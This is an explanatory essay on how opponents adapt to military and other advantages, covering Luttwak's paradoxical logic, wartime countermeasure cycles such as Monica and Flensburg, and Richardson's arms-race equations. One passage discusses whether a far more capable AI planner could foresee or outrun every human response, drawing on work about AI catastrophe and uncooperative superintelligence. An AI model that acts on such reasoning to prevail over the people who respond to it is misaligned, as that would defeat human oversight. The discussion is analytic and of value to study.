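# Adversary adaptation and the paradoxical logic of strategy: judging whether an advantage will last

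## What it means to plan against an opponent who adapts

Adversary adaptation means that one side in a contest changes its equipment, tactics, organisation or alliances in response to what the other side does. It occurs in war, policing, commerce, computer security and competitive games. Advantages tend to wear off because a weapon or plan that works gives opponents a reason to change, and once they have changed, it may work less well or not at all. How often and how soon this happens depends on the contest, and some advantages last long enough to decide it. Anyone judging a claimed advantage therefore needs to know more than how well it works today.

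### Bridges and battles

Designing a bridge is hard in a different way. Loads and winds vary, and the river even responds to the bridge, since water speeds up around a pier and digs out the bed beneath it. But the river follows known laws, and no opponent is searching the design for a weak joint, so a method that has worked on a hundred rivers will probably work on the next similar one.

Past success is a weaker guide when an opponent can react. In *On War*, his treatise of the 1820s, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz distinguished war from the mechanical arts because those arts work on inanimate matter, while war is directed against "a living and reacting force". He thought war was closer to business competition than to any art. He also criticized theorists of his day who wanted a science of war as exact as construction. Some based their systems on troop numbers, others on supply,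 and one on the angle between an army and its base. Clausewitz objected that such systems considered only one side's activity, and that the interplay of action and reaction by its nature works against a regular plan.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) states the same distinction in the notation of machine learning. The usual model of a decision made in steps contains a rule, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching situation s′ when the planner takes action a in situation s. The planner's policy, π, is its way of choosing actions. In the bridge problem, P is the same whatever π is. When other people watch the policy and change their behaviour in response, the planner faces a different rule, P_π, which depends on the policy itself, even though the laws of physics haven't changed. For instance, an employer who starts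 screening job applications by algorithm may soon receive applications that candidates have rewritten to suit the algorithm, and the old applications used to tune it are then no longer a good sample.

Trivedi and colleagues go further and call one-sided optimisation "self-undermining" because the harder a planner exploits regularities in how others used to behave, the faster those others change and the sooner the regularities vanish. They argue this from theory rather than measurement, and they assume that the others can change.

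### Grenades, netting and hooks

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018), a study of homemade bombs in Afghanistan, describes an example of adaptation from Stalingrad in the Second World War. Soldiers trying to clear a building threw grenades through the windows. The defenders covered the windows with chicken wire. The attackers then attached fish hooks to their grenades so that they would snag in the wire and explode there.

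According to TheCollector's *10 Things You May Not Know About the Battle of Stalingrad*, a popular history article, the Germans hung the wire and the Soviets added the hooks. Spencer and Geroux (2021), in a case study for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe buildings and single floors that changed hands dozens of times, which would explain why the Germans were defending a position even though they were trying to take the city. The story is an anecdote without dates or counts, so it illustrates how such an exchange works but isn't evidence of how common they are.

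The grenade through the window is a *measure*, meaning a new weapon, tactic or plan. The wire is a *countermeasure*, an answer by the opponent that reduces the measure's effect but rarely cancels it. The hooks were the attackers' answer to the wire. They probably recovered only part of what the attackers had lost, since a grenade that explodes in a window frame does less harm inside than one that lands in the middle of the room.

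*Adaptation* is a wider term than countermeasure, because it also covers changes that leave the original weapon untouched. Trebbi and colleagues draw an example from an American account of the Vietnam War. The US 9th Infantry Division, operating in the Mekong Delta, at first fought large conventional battles against the Viet Cong. Over time the Viet Cong began to evade the division and mounted only occasional offensives. This gave American firepower fewer targets, though the Viet Cong had no device that could defeat it. The change was so great that the Americans' earlier statistics on which tactics worked lost much of their value.

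*Response time* is the interval between the first use of a measure and the point at which a working countermeasure is in general use. One squad putting up wire netting does not end the interval. Nobody seems to have recorded the response time for the window netting. If the whole exchange took place at Stalingrad, both countermeasures appeared during the battle, which lasted a little over five months, from 23 August 1942 to 2 February 1943.

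An *asymmetric response* counters an opponent's strength by different, usually cheaper, means instead of matching it. German attacks at Stalingrad typically began with air strikes and artillery, followed by infantry supported by tanks. One Soviet response required nerve and training but no air force. As Spencer and Geroux describe it, small groups stayed so close to the German front line that aircraft and artillery lost much of their effect, because bombing them would have meant bombing Germans too.

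### Four conditions for an advantage to erode

Opponents do not always adapt as they did in these stories. A reaction wears down an advantage only if the opponent survives the measure, notices it, has the resources to answer it and has time to field the answer. If any of these conditions is not met, the advantage lasts for as long as that remains so.

An opponent has to survive to adapt, so it matters who counts as the opponent. After the German 6th Army surrendered at Stalingrad, it could no longer use what its men had learned about window netting. But other groups can learn the same lessons. Trebbi and colleagues note that the Irish Republican Army passed bomb and mortar designs to armed groups in Colombia, Palestine and Spain, and that insurgents in southern Thailand based recent devices on ones from Iraq. Destroying one group does little to protect a measure if the group's allies and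 imitators have been watching.

The opponent also has to notice that something has changed, and roughly what. Sometimes this is easy. Canadian troops in Afghanistan used an armoured vehicle, the Nyala, that a single anti-tank mine could not destroy. The Taliban could see their mines failing and began to stack explosives together. A measure that leaves fewer traces may go unanswered for longer. In *Strategy*, a talk on his book of that name, Edward Luttwak (2002) treats surprise as a period when the other side is not reacting and the usual difficulty of conflict is suspended.

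An opponent can counter an advantage only if it has the means to do so. The richer side cannot always count on this limit, as the war in Afghanistan showed. An American agency set up to defeat homemade bombs spent $2.3 billion developing and fielding a jammer against triggers made from two-way radios and garage-door openers. The insurgents switched to another kind of trigger that cost about as much as the old one. In other cases, the opponent knows what would help but cannot supply it. Once Soviet forces had surrounded the German 6th Army, it needed 550 tons of supplies a day by air. The Luftwaffe delivered about sixty, and the Soviets made even that harder by pushing the German airfields further back and placing anti-aircraft guns along the route.

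Time is the condition people most often misjudge, because it depends on how quickly the opponent responds relative to how quickly the measure has its decisive effect. In Afghanistan, the Coalition put rollers in front of vehicles to set off pressure-plate bombs, and insurgents responded by placing the explosive some distance behind the plate, so that it went off under the vehicle when the roller reached the plate. Trebbi and colleagues date that exchange to 2006 and 2007. The war went on for years afterwards, so the insurgents' response was quick enough to matter. At Stalingrad, the Soviets built up more than 700,000 soldiers on the flanks during the autumn of 1942, then completed the encirclement in five days, from 19 to 23 November. An opponent that needed even a month to respond would have been surrounded before it could do so.

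The military records on countermeasures were too sensitive for public analysis, so Trebbi and colleagues could not show directly that insurgents in Afghanistan had learned to defeat each new device. They infer it from examples like these and because the bombs did not become less effective as the equipment against them improved. They acknowledge that badly spent money would produce much the same pattern, though they think it unlikely that the equipment was useless from the start.

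An opponent will adapt only if all four conditions hold, so confidence in each condition does not justify the same confidence that the opponent will adapt. For example, if each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Somebody who doubts that the opponent will adapt needs only one condition to fail, but has to say which one and why. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly ask that arguments about AI catastrophe separately support every step from an initial failure to a permanent loss.

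### Three meanings of "smarter"

People who disagree about whether intelligence can overcome adaptation often have different abilities in mind. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the ability to solve technical problems from "strategic competence", which includes anticipating how others will respond and revising a plan when they do. An excellent grenade designer might never have thought of the chicken wire. The distinction is useful, but judging whether an advantage will last also requires separating the abilities to foresee replies, invent new moves and act faster.

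In the example of the soldiers outside the building, an attacker with more foresight expects the wire and arrives on the first day with hooks already fitted, or saves the grenades until they can decide something larger. A more inventive attacker may not anticipate the wire, but when it appears he finds another way in, and then another. A faster attacker clears the building before anybody inside has found the wire.

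Foresight lets a planner choose measures that the opponent will be slow to notice or will lack the means to answer. Speed affects how much time the opponent has to answer. Invention changes none of the four conditions, but it replaces each measure the opponent has answered with a new one, which is enough only while new measures come at least as quickly as the answers. A planner can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. Luttwak credits the great captains of history with two of the three, saying that they had a different idea and that they moved faster than anybody else because they thought faster, though only a little faster. His examples are human commanders facing other humans, so they cannot show what a much larger difference in speed would do.

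### The dispute

The argument over very capable AI is about that larger margin. One side holds that a planner far more intelligent than its opponents would foresee or outrun every response they could make. On this view, an opponent's response follows from what the opponent knows, owns and wants, and a good enough reasoner can predict it from those facts, much as a good enough engineer can predict how a river will affect a pier. Adaptation would then make prediction harder without making it a different kind of task. Trivedi and colleagues reject this view but present it as an objection to their own. They also note that AI can carry out in days policy changes that might take an organisation months, while new skills, laws and customs take weeks, months or years. This favours the view they reject, because a planner with that lead might not need to foresee much.

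The other side holds that opponents who react limit how much intelligence can help a planner. The planner knows its opponents from how they behaved before the measure, and the measure changes that behavior. Their response also depends on what they expect the planner to do next, so the planner is trying to predict people who are trying to predict it. Trivedi and colleagues describe the extreme case as an AI that could anticipate every course of events except those that include the response to its own deployment. The side that responds also often has the easier job, because it can see the measure and only has to defeat it. People could nail up chicken wire against a grenade without being better engineers than its designer. Plans also need materials and other people's cooperation, which intelligence does not automatically provide.

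Neither argument is complete. The argument from prediction depends on the planner being able to learn the relevant facts about the opponent in enough detail and in time. The argument from reaction depends on the four conditions holding, and it does not apply to a planner who wins before anyone can respond. Trivedi and colleagues mainly ask whether an AI built without regard to other people's responses would cooperate with them, and they expect such systems to keep working well in narrow domains. Their thesis does not imply that such a system would lose a fight.

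Both sides can agree that people react. They disagree about which of the four conditions a smarter planner could reliably break, and what kind of intelligence that would take. Settling this requires several narrower judgements rather than general comparisons of intelligence, and they are discussed below in roughly the order a planner meets them. The first is whether success will provoke a reaction, as predicted by Luttwak's "paradoxical logic", in which winning courses of action turn into their opposites, or whether the rival is acting for its own reasons. The next is how quickly each side adapts and what resources each response takes. The planner must then decide when to use a surprise, when to stop an offensive, whether to rely on speed, and whether to look instead for an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player gains by changing alone. Drug resistance and superhuman game programs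 test some of these judgements. They come before the question of whether an AI could foresee countermeasures, or win before anyone adapted, because there is little evidence on that question without them.

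## Deciding whether success will provoke its own reversal

An advantage can fade, which a planner can prepare for by keeping a replacement ready. It can also reverse, which is worse because, from some point on, every further use harms its owner. In *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987, revised 2001), Luttwak describes a paradoxical logic in which success tends to turn against a winner who keeps doing what worked. He applies it to everything from a single weapon to the rise of a great power.

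### Two roads

Luttwak starts with an advancing force that can take either of two roads to its objective. One is broad, direct and well paved, and the other is narrow, winding and unpaved. A lorry driver in peacetime would take the good road. But in war the enemy can also see that the good road is easier, and will probably put his strongest defences there. The bad road may then be the better choice, because its poor condition has kept the enemy away.

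Choosing the worst option still weakens one's own force. It tires the men, wears out vehicles, uses more supplies and produces stragglers who miss the fight. Secrecy also weakens the force. Before the failed American attempt in April 1980 to rescue diplomats held in Iran, strict security kept the army, air force and marine units from rehearsing together. Luttwak therefore doesn't recommend the worst option as a rule. It helps only when it weakens the enemy's reaction more than it weakens one's own force.

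The attacker is also certain to lose strength but may not achieve surprise. In July 1943 the German army sent two thousand tanks to cut off a bulge in the Soviet line around Kursk. The bulge looked vulnerable on the map, so it was an obvious target, much like the good road, and Soviet intelligence had uncovered the plan. The Germans ran into minefields and layers of antitank defences, with massed Soviet tanks behind them.

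An enemy who reasons as Luttwak does may guard the bad road instead. Steven Postrel, who teaches business strategy, discusses this in *The Paradoxes of War*, his review of Luttwak's book for Reason. He points out that the reversals can end in an equilibrium if each general chooses between the roads with the right probabilities.

### From one choice to a run of victories

Luttwak's larger claim is that a successful method, if repeated, eventually undoes its own success. The enemy learns what to expect and moves his forces to meet it. Neutral states begin to fear that they will be next, and the defeated find allies among them. Meanwhile, the victor's army gets farther from its bases. If the victor carries on in the same way, he passes the culminating point, where an attacker no longer has the strength to hold what he has won, and his gains start to become losses.

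Luttwak's central idea is that all action in conflict turns into its opposite by way of a culminating point. In a footnote to his 1989 lectures at Yale, he wrote that he had derived it from Clausewitz, and he traced it further back, through Hegel and Nicholas of Cusa, to Heraclitus. The idea is best known from Clausewitz's account of armies that advance too far. Luttwak's own contribution is mostly to apply it more widely, to weapons, alliances and even peace.

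He also distinguishes sharply between war and business, where a firm with a good product can usually do well by selling more of it. Postrel disputes this distinction because firms that set prices or try to keep rivals out of a market also face opponents who respond. He adds that high costs can sometimes be more profitable than low ones. Postrel seems right, since competitors can still respond even though law and custom limit what they may do.

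### The same weapon at five levels

Luttwak divides strategy into technical, tactical, operational, theatre and grand strategic levels (Hood, 2020, *The Logic of War and Peace*). Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Luttwak's main example is a Cold War proposal to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with large numbers of infantry carrying guided antitank missiles.

At the technical level, where one weapon meets another, the missile looks superb because a cheap device destroys an expensive tank. At the tactical level, where units fight, the crew has to find a clear line of fire in bad weather or broken terrain and keep its nerve under shelling. At the operational level, where commanders handle large formations, the attacker can mass tanks on a few narrow sectors and overwhelm the missile teams there. Across the theatre, most of the teams are in the wrong place,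 because the attacker chooses where to strike and men on foot can't move quickly enough to help. Postrel found this analysis convincing, though the invasion never came and nobody tested it.

Grand strategy adds politics, economics and alliances, so the reaction may come from someone outside the fight. Adversaries may also react to a weapon without finding a device that defeats it. Luttwak (2002) imagined an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could beat and concluded that the effect would be "no more tanks", which would leave the weapon without targets.

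Luttwak's largest example is nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s the US Army planned to give them to every echelon down to the battalion, which would have the Davy Crockett, a weapon with a range of a mile and a quarter. The Soviet Union cut about 1.5 million men from its ground forces in 1957–59, many of them from the artillery, and relied on nuclear rockets and missiles instead. Thirty years later, as Luttwak told his Yale audience, both armies again trained and equipped themselves mainly for non-nuclear war. Nuclear weapons had become less useful militarily even as their numbers rose, but this was not a full reversal, because they continued to deter attack.

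### Specialised weapons

Luttwak thinks highly specialised weapons are the easiest to counter. A weapon built for one job can be cheaper or deadlier than a general-purpose one, but the enemy needs to change only the feature that the weapon depends on. General-purpose equipment usually still has other uses after the enemy adapts. Hood adds that buying a single model to save money spreads any weakness through the whole force, and that unremarkable equipment tends to keep its modest value for longer. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes Luttwak urging armed forces to develop "diverse second-best equipment" alongside the best, although engineers will see little merit in it.

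Serrate, a British device of the Second World War, fits the claim well. It let night-fighter crews steer towards the radar signals of German night fighters. Streetly, in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, reports that one squadron flew 233 sorties with it between June and September 1943, made 1,180 contacts and claimed thirteen aircraft destroyed. In the summer of 1944 the Luftwaffe switched to a radar on another frequency, and the squadron reported seven contacts in all of July.

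The Germans may not even have had Serrate in mind. According to Heroes Of Our Time's *One of Our Junkers Has Landed*, the new radar also worked through Window, the metal strips that British bombers dropped to confuse radar operators. The example shows how little an enemy may need to change to defeat a specialised weapon. Showing that such weapons fail sooner on average would take a count of both specialised and general ones.

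### Monica

Monica, a radar in the tails of British bombers, ended up helping the enemy find those bombers, whereas Serrate had only stopped finding the enemy. The Royal Air Force introduced Monica in early 1943 to warn crews of fighters approaching from behind. It sent signals to the rear and bleeped when an aircraft reflected them. Aircrew Remembered, a website about wartime aircrews, reports that bleeps from other bombers could hide a German fighter's, and that by March 1943 the Germans had taken Monica sets from aircraft they had shot down.

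A radar of this kind has to transmit, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. The Germans built one, called Flensburg, which showed night-fighter crews the direction of Monica's signals. Heroes Of Our Time dates its use from the end of 1943. By then Bomber Command was sending its bombers in concentrated streams, so a fighter that followed the signals could find many targets.

The British learned of this by luck. Early on 13 July 1944 a lost German crew, nearly out of fuel and believing they were near Berlin, landed a Junkers 88 carrying Flensburg at Woodbridge in Suffolk. Intelligence officers produced a report on the aircraft within 72 hours, and Derek Jackson, a physicist serving as a radar officer, tested the receiver against Monica. He found that it could detect bombers from 45 miles away and perhaps from 130.

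Bomber Command did not believe Jackson, even after he repeated the trial with a few Lancaster bombers. At the end of August, after a demonstration with more than seventy Lancasters, its commander, Sir Arthur Harris, finally ordered crews to switch Monica off or remove it. According to Heroes Of Our Time, the German screens went blank in early September.

On these dates, the Germans took less than a year to field Flensburg, and British bombers kept transmitting for about eight months after that. For roughly the last seven weeks, the British had a Flensburg receiver. The reversal happened both because the Germans built a countermeasure and because the British kept using Monica after it had become a danger to them.

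It is uncertain how many bombers were lost because fighters homed in on Monica's signals. Aircrew Remembered repeats the aviation writer Bill Gunston's judgement that no other single device caused more bomber losses, but gives no count. Bombers also carried a ground-mapping radar, H2S, whose signals attracted fighters too. Some of the RAF's own fighter crews still found Monica useful. Streetly describes how a Mosquito crew would let an aircraft behind them come within 5,000 feet, then turn through a full circle to get behind it. Monica had become harmful to bombers, but it still helped crews who wanted to fight a pursuer rather than escape one.

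### Can the thesis be wrong?

Monica fits Luttwak's argument neatly, but one might ask what evidence would contradict it. In a sentence that Warbird Forum quotes from his book, Luttwak says a course of action will tend to evolve into its opposite "unless" some outside change in circumstances outweighs the logic. Either outcome therefore confirms his thesis, because he can attribute a winner's collapse to the logic and a winner's continued success to an outside change.

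Luttwak's later book on China adds another exception. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, he expects other states to combine against a rising power only until it passes a "culminating point of resistance", after which they submit. Both responses are plausible, but unless the theory specifies where that point lies, a planner cannot use it to predict which to expect.

Echevarria's history in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?* (2010) supports the charge, though he does not make it in these terms. He argues that outside factors are always at work in war. Germany's victory over France in 1940 owed much to Allied errors, including the failure to attack German supply columns stuck in traffic in the Ardennes. In 1941, Nazi policies of ethnic cleansing and genocide took resources from the invasion of the Soviet Union. If every campaign contains such factors, Luttwak's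 exception is always available.

The tendency Luttwak describes may be real even when other forces hide it, but a forecaster also needs to know how strong it is. A stronger defence of Luttwak is that he sometimes makes predictions specific enough to check. He predicted that resistance would slow or partly reverse China's rise, and the Claremont review lists Japan, Australia, India, Vietnam and others as part of an alignment already forming. The reviewer also objects that no culminating point is fixed, because skilful leaders can judge their rivals' likely reactions and gain a lot before meeting serious resistance.

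Echevarria's main complaint is that Luttwak mistakes what Clausewitz called war's grammar, the practical rules of fighting and supply, for its logic, which comes from political aims. Luttwak's theory would suggest that the Red Army halted near Warsaw in the summer of 1944 because it had to recover from its own advance. Echevarria says that Stalin stopped it so that the Germans could crush the Polish uprising. He also denies that there is any paradox, because an army that outruns its supplies fails for ordinary reasons, and a general who accepts one risk to reduce another is being logical.

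A planner can accept most of this and still expect a reaction. Echevarria calls the likely reactions to outstanding success "remarkably predictable", so he and Luttwak are closer on that point than their vocabulary suggests. But Echevarria's point about policy changes the forecast, because a government decides whether to go on, and its aims matter as much as the army's fuel supply. Success can also attract support. Romania, a German ally, changed sides as the Soviets advanced, which is the opposite of neutrals joining against a winner.

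### Opponents who grow stronger and opponents who break

A further objection is that opponents differ too much for one rule to fit them all. Zilincik (2020), in *Antifragile Adversaries*, sorts them by what fighting does to their military capability. Fragile adversaries lose it, resilient ones replace what they lose, and antifragile ones gain more. The term "antifragile" comes from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for things that benefit from stress, as muscles do from exercise.

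Zilincik uses Thebes as an example of an opponent that grew stronger. Thebes lost to Sparta at Nemea in 394 BC and fought it to a standstill at Coronea that same year. The Thebans then developed new tactics and kinds of units, routing the Spartans at Tegyra in 375 and beating them heavily at Leuctra in 371 and Mantinea in 362. One Spartan sarcastically congratulated his king on having taught the Thebans how to fight.

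Hannibal and the American Confederacy both did well early in their wars, but their enemies then wore down their forces and defeated them. Hannibal's run of victories ended in defeat, as Luttwak would expect, but Rome's success lasted. Rome won the war and, after another one, destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, so Carthage never reversed the result. The same events therefore count as a reversal if we follow only Hannibal, and as a lasting success if we follow Rome to the end. Any collection of famous reversals has this problem, because each one is also a victory for somebody.

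Zilincik partly defends Luttwak by arguing that the attacker helps decide what kind of opponent he faces. An opponent grows stronger only if it can survive the attacks and they leave it time to improve. Sparta's repeated but indecisive campaigns met both conditions, while a rapid campaign or an overwhelming battle might not have. Zilincik thinks fragile adversaries are the most common kind, which would make an enemy that grows stronger under attack the exception, but he gives no count.

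He concedes that a planner can reliably identify the type of opponent only after fighting has begun. Relative resources and a record of learning from past wars give some indication beforehand, but neither is decisive. In 2000, an observer could easily have mistaken the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, for an opponent that thrived on war. Echevarria reports that it had grown from about 2,000 fighters in 1982 to between 15,000 and 20,000, helped by drug money. But it did not fundamentally change its methods, and the US military later put its strength at about 9,000. Desertions among its mid-level members rose from 529 in 2002 to 3,027 in 2008.

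### Making the forecast before the outcome

To use Luttwak's thesis to judge whether an advantage will last, an analyst has to write down in advance who will react, what they will use, roughly when, and whether the side with the advantage will stop in time. Without those details, the prediction that success will provoke a reaction can't be proved wrong by any particular date.

In the spring of 1943, someone assessing Monica could have worked out much of this without having heard of Flensburg. Every set broadcast its position, and the Germans had captured examples and had a strong reason to look for bombers at night. The remaining question was whether Bomber Command would notice and act. More generally, a reversal is more likely when each use of a measure gives the opponent something to exploit, such as a signal, a long supply line or a grievance that brings in allies. It is also more likely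 when the owner relies on the measure too much to give it up.

The evidence against a reversal has to be just as specific. For example, the opponent may be losing territory, trained people or factories faster than it can replace them. Possible allies may be joining the winner, as Romania did. The owner may be watching for trouble and be willing to withdraw the measure. A side with greater resources can also survive losing any one advantage. Hood notes that Luttwak himself expects the better-supplied side to win when neither side acts strategically.

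The air war over Germany shows that past reversals are not enough to predict another. Jack Furner, a Bomber Command navigator who spoke at the same seminar as Streetly, recalled average losses of about 5 per cent per raid in mid-1943. On the first raid with Window, against Hamburg that July, losses were 1.5 per cent. The Germans adjusted, and the RAF soon lost forty of 600 aircraft over Peenemünde, or nearly 7 per cent. Harris's official despatch describes the same pattern with later devices, as losses fell sharply and then rose again. The pattern stopped in September 1944, when Allied armies had advanced across France and Belgium, the German defences were breaking up, and the jamming effort had reached full strength. The Germans never recovered, although anyone projecting from the earlier swings would have expected them to.

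A fall in performance does not prove there was a countermeasure either. After the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, British engineers corrected a fault in their jammer against X-Gerät, the radio-beam system that had guided the leading bombers. Later raids did less concentrated damage, and British intelligence credited the jammer. Long after the war, another speaker at the seminar asked the German unit's radio operators about the jamming, and none remembered hearing it. An officer explained that the unit had sent out decoy beams for the British to jam. The speaker then found only four cases of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports. He concluded that Coventry had suffered so badly because a full moon and clear sky had exposed a weakly defended city full of old timbered buildings. Claims of a reaction need more direct evidence, such as a captured receiver that investigators can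 switch on and test.

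## Checking whether the rival is reacting to you at all

A state may bring out a new weapon soon after its rival does for reasons unrelated to that rival, such as keeping its factories in work or countering a third country. A planner needs to know whether the rival is reacting, because holding back a measure will restrain only a rival who would have responded to it. The longest argument on this point concerns nuclear weapons, where the *action-reaction thesis* holds that rival states arm mainly in response to each other.

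### McNamara's speech

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave the action-reaction thesis its best-known form in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that a nuclear build-up by either superpower, or even a realistic prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either side intended (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014).

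His main example was the anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, an interceptor meant to destroy incoming warheads. In *Mutual Deterrence*, an extract from the speech, McNamara (1967) argued that American security depended on being able to devastate an attacker even after a surprise strike. He reckoned that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on alert would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If Soviet leaders reasoned the same way, an American ABM system would threaten their own ability to retaliate. According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he expected them to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He had already explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit that June, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

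McNamara also said that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case". If both sides do so, each prepares for more than it expects, then sees the other's extra weapons and prepares for still more. George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, took up the argument in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969), warning that recent decisions by both governments might leave both sides less secure. He considered reducing each side's uncertainty about the other essential to slowing the race.

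Yet McNamara used the same speech to announce that the United States would build an ABM system, a thin one to defend against China. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair and looks to bureaucratic and domestic politics to explain it. A RAND Corporation analyst quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* thought the system's real purpose was to give American negotiators something to bargain with. On either account, China's missiles were only part of the reason for building it.

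### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had already turned the idea of mutual arming into a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' annual arms spending, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's spending is rising. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first state responds to the second's spending. The term −ax slows the rise, because arms become harder to pay for as the first state's own spending grows. The constant g represents grievances, which push spending up regardless of what the rival does. A negative g would represent goodwill. For the second state, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

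Suppose that a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.4 and g = h = 10. When both states spend 100, each state's spending is pushed up by 40 a year by its rival's spending and by 10 by grievance, and held down by 50 by its own spending, so it stays at 100. At 50 each, spending rises by 5 a year, and at 150 each it falls by 5, so both states settle at 100. If k and l are 0.6 instead, spending rises by 20 a year at 100 each and by 30 a year at 200 each, and it never settles.

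The two sides settle if the product of their drags exceeds the product of their responses (ab > kl). With ab at 0.25, they settle in the first case, where kl is 0.16, but not in the second, where it is 0.36. If only one state responds, kl is zero and there can be no spiral, however strongly that state responds. Grievances affect the level at which the two sides settle, but not whether they settle. For the first state, that level is (bg + kh)/(ab − kl).

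The stable case also shows how much restraint could achieve. If the second state disarmed completely, the first would come down from 100 to 20, the level its grievances alone would support. If the first state were not responding to its rival, the rival's disarmament would not bring it down at all.

Two states can arm in step without reacting to each other. In the stable example, with both sides starting from zero, each raises its spending by 10 − 0.1x a year and reaches about 63 after ten years. Two states that ignore each other, with k = l = 0, a = b = 0.1 and g = h = 10, would follow exactly the same path. An observer could tell the two pairs apart only if one state changed its spending for reasons of its own. If one state's spending jumped from 100 to 150, its rival would start adding 20 a year in the first pair and nothing in the second.

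Runaway arms growth can't continue for long. A 1958 study by the National Planning Association supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million missiles to destroy the Soviet missiles. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter points out that half a million missiles would have cost more than America's national product. Governments want other things too, so they would have stopped long before then.

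### Fifty-one forecasts

Wohlstetter mainly disputed the belief that American planners habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. He collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed. Most forecasts gave a high and a low figure.

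| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Average middle forecast, as a share of the actual number | High forecasts that exceeded the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 67% | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 2 |

Only two of the 51 middle forecasts were too high. The totals understate the error, because they include missiles that the Soviets had already built or started by the time of each forecast. Beyond those, the Soviets added three times as many intercontinental missiles as the middle forecast had projected, and twice as many submarine missiles.

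This is good evidence that forecasters did not habitually overestimate numbers in that decade. It is weaker than 51 separate tests would be, since the forecasts concern only four Soviet programmes and one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have made most of them wrong. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, whose reply appeared alongside Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), also objected that he had counted missiles and ignored their quality. In 1970 the Pentagon had said that the Soviets might put several separately aimed warheads on their largest missile by mid-1971, but in 1974 they were still testing such warheads, on a newer generation of missiles.

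A further difficulty is that planners prepare for more weapons than they expect the rival to deploy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to the president, reported that the Soviets were deploying protected missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had predicted, but not faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the Pentagon had based its programme. American officials had therefore forecast too few missiles but prepared for at least as many as arrived. An article in The New York Review of Books claims that Soviet forces seldom exceeded the official worst case, which seems to flatly contradict Wohlstetter. Part of the disagreement is over which figure counts as the worst case.

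In his second article, Wohlstetter examines whether American spending had spiralled at all. In 1974 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from peaks above $19 billion between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. Soviet forces grew quickly for much of that time, and their operational intercontinental launchers rose from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

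In Richardson's terms, Brown thought the Soviet response coefficient was about zero, but the American one need not have been. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the large American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as mostly a reaction to the Soviet modernisation programme.

### A defence that never came

Falling budgets can also hide a reaction. During these years the United States was developing MIRVs, multiple warheads carried on one missile and aimed at different targets. They gave a defender many more objects to shoot down, and American officials justified them by pointing to Soviet missile defences.

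Those defences hardly existed. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who also replied to Wohlstetter, recalled an estimate that the Soviets would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. In its 1967 statement to Congress, the Pentagon had told planners to assume some sort of ABM system around the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. According to Halperin and Stone, almost all intelligence analysts accepted within a year that one of the two suspected systems had no ABM role, and the other never spread beyond Moscow.

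The United States had therefore reacted to a forecast. Anyone comparing American warheads with Soviet interceptors would find a large increase in warheads but almost no interceptors, and might conclude that the two were unrelated.

Nitze thought the forecast had been reasonable when it was made. The Soviets had tested a system called Griffon against both aircraft and missile warheads, but later decided that it would not work against MIRVs and kept only its role against aircraft. If he is right, Soviet planners reacted to MIRVs by not building the missile defence that MIRVs were meant to counter, and a count of weapons can't detect that kind of reaction. But Nitze was recalling events he had taken part in, and his account is hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that American intelligence had misread the Soviet programme.

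McNamara's refusal to build a heavy ABM system followed the same pattern on the American side. Wohlstetter notes that McNamara rejected it because the Soviets had so many missiles and could add more. The larger threat made building a defense look futile. Richardson's equations cannot represent this, because with a positive k a bigger threat always raises spending.

Wohlstetter warned that if "reaction" covers building more, building less and carrying on as before, the thesis that rivals react to each other becomes a "portentous tautology". Luttwak's "unless" has the same weakness. To show that somebody cancelled a weapon in reaction to a rival, you need evidence that they had planned to build it and that the rival's measure changed their minds.

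### Reasons at home

McNamara's speech also gave a second, less noticed explanation for arms racing. He described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which people press from many directions to buy far too much of any system that works well. That pressure comes from inside a country and would continue even if the rival did nothing. In 1962 McNamara had himself advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it".

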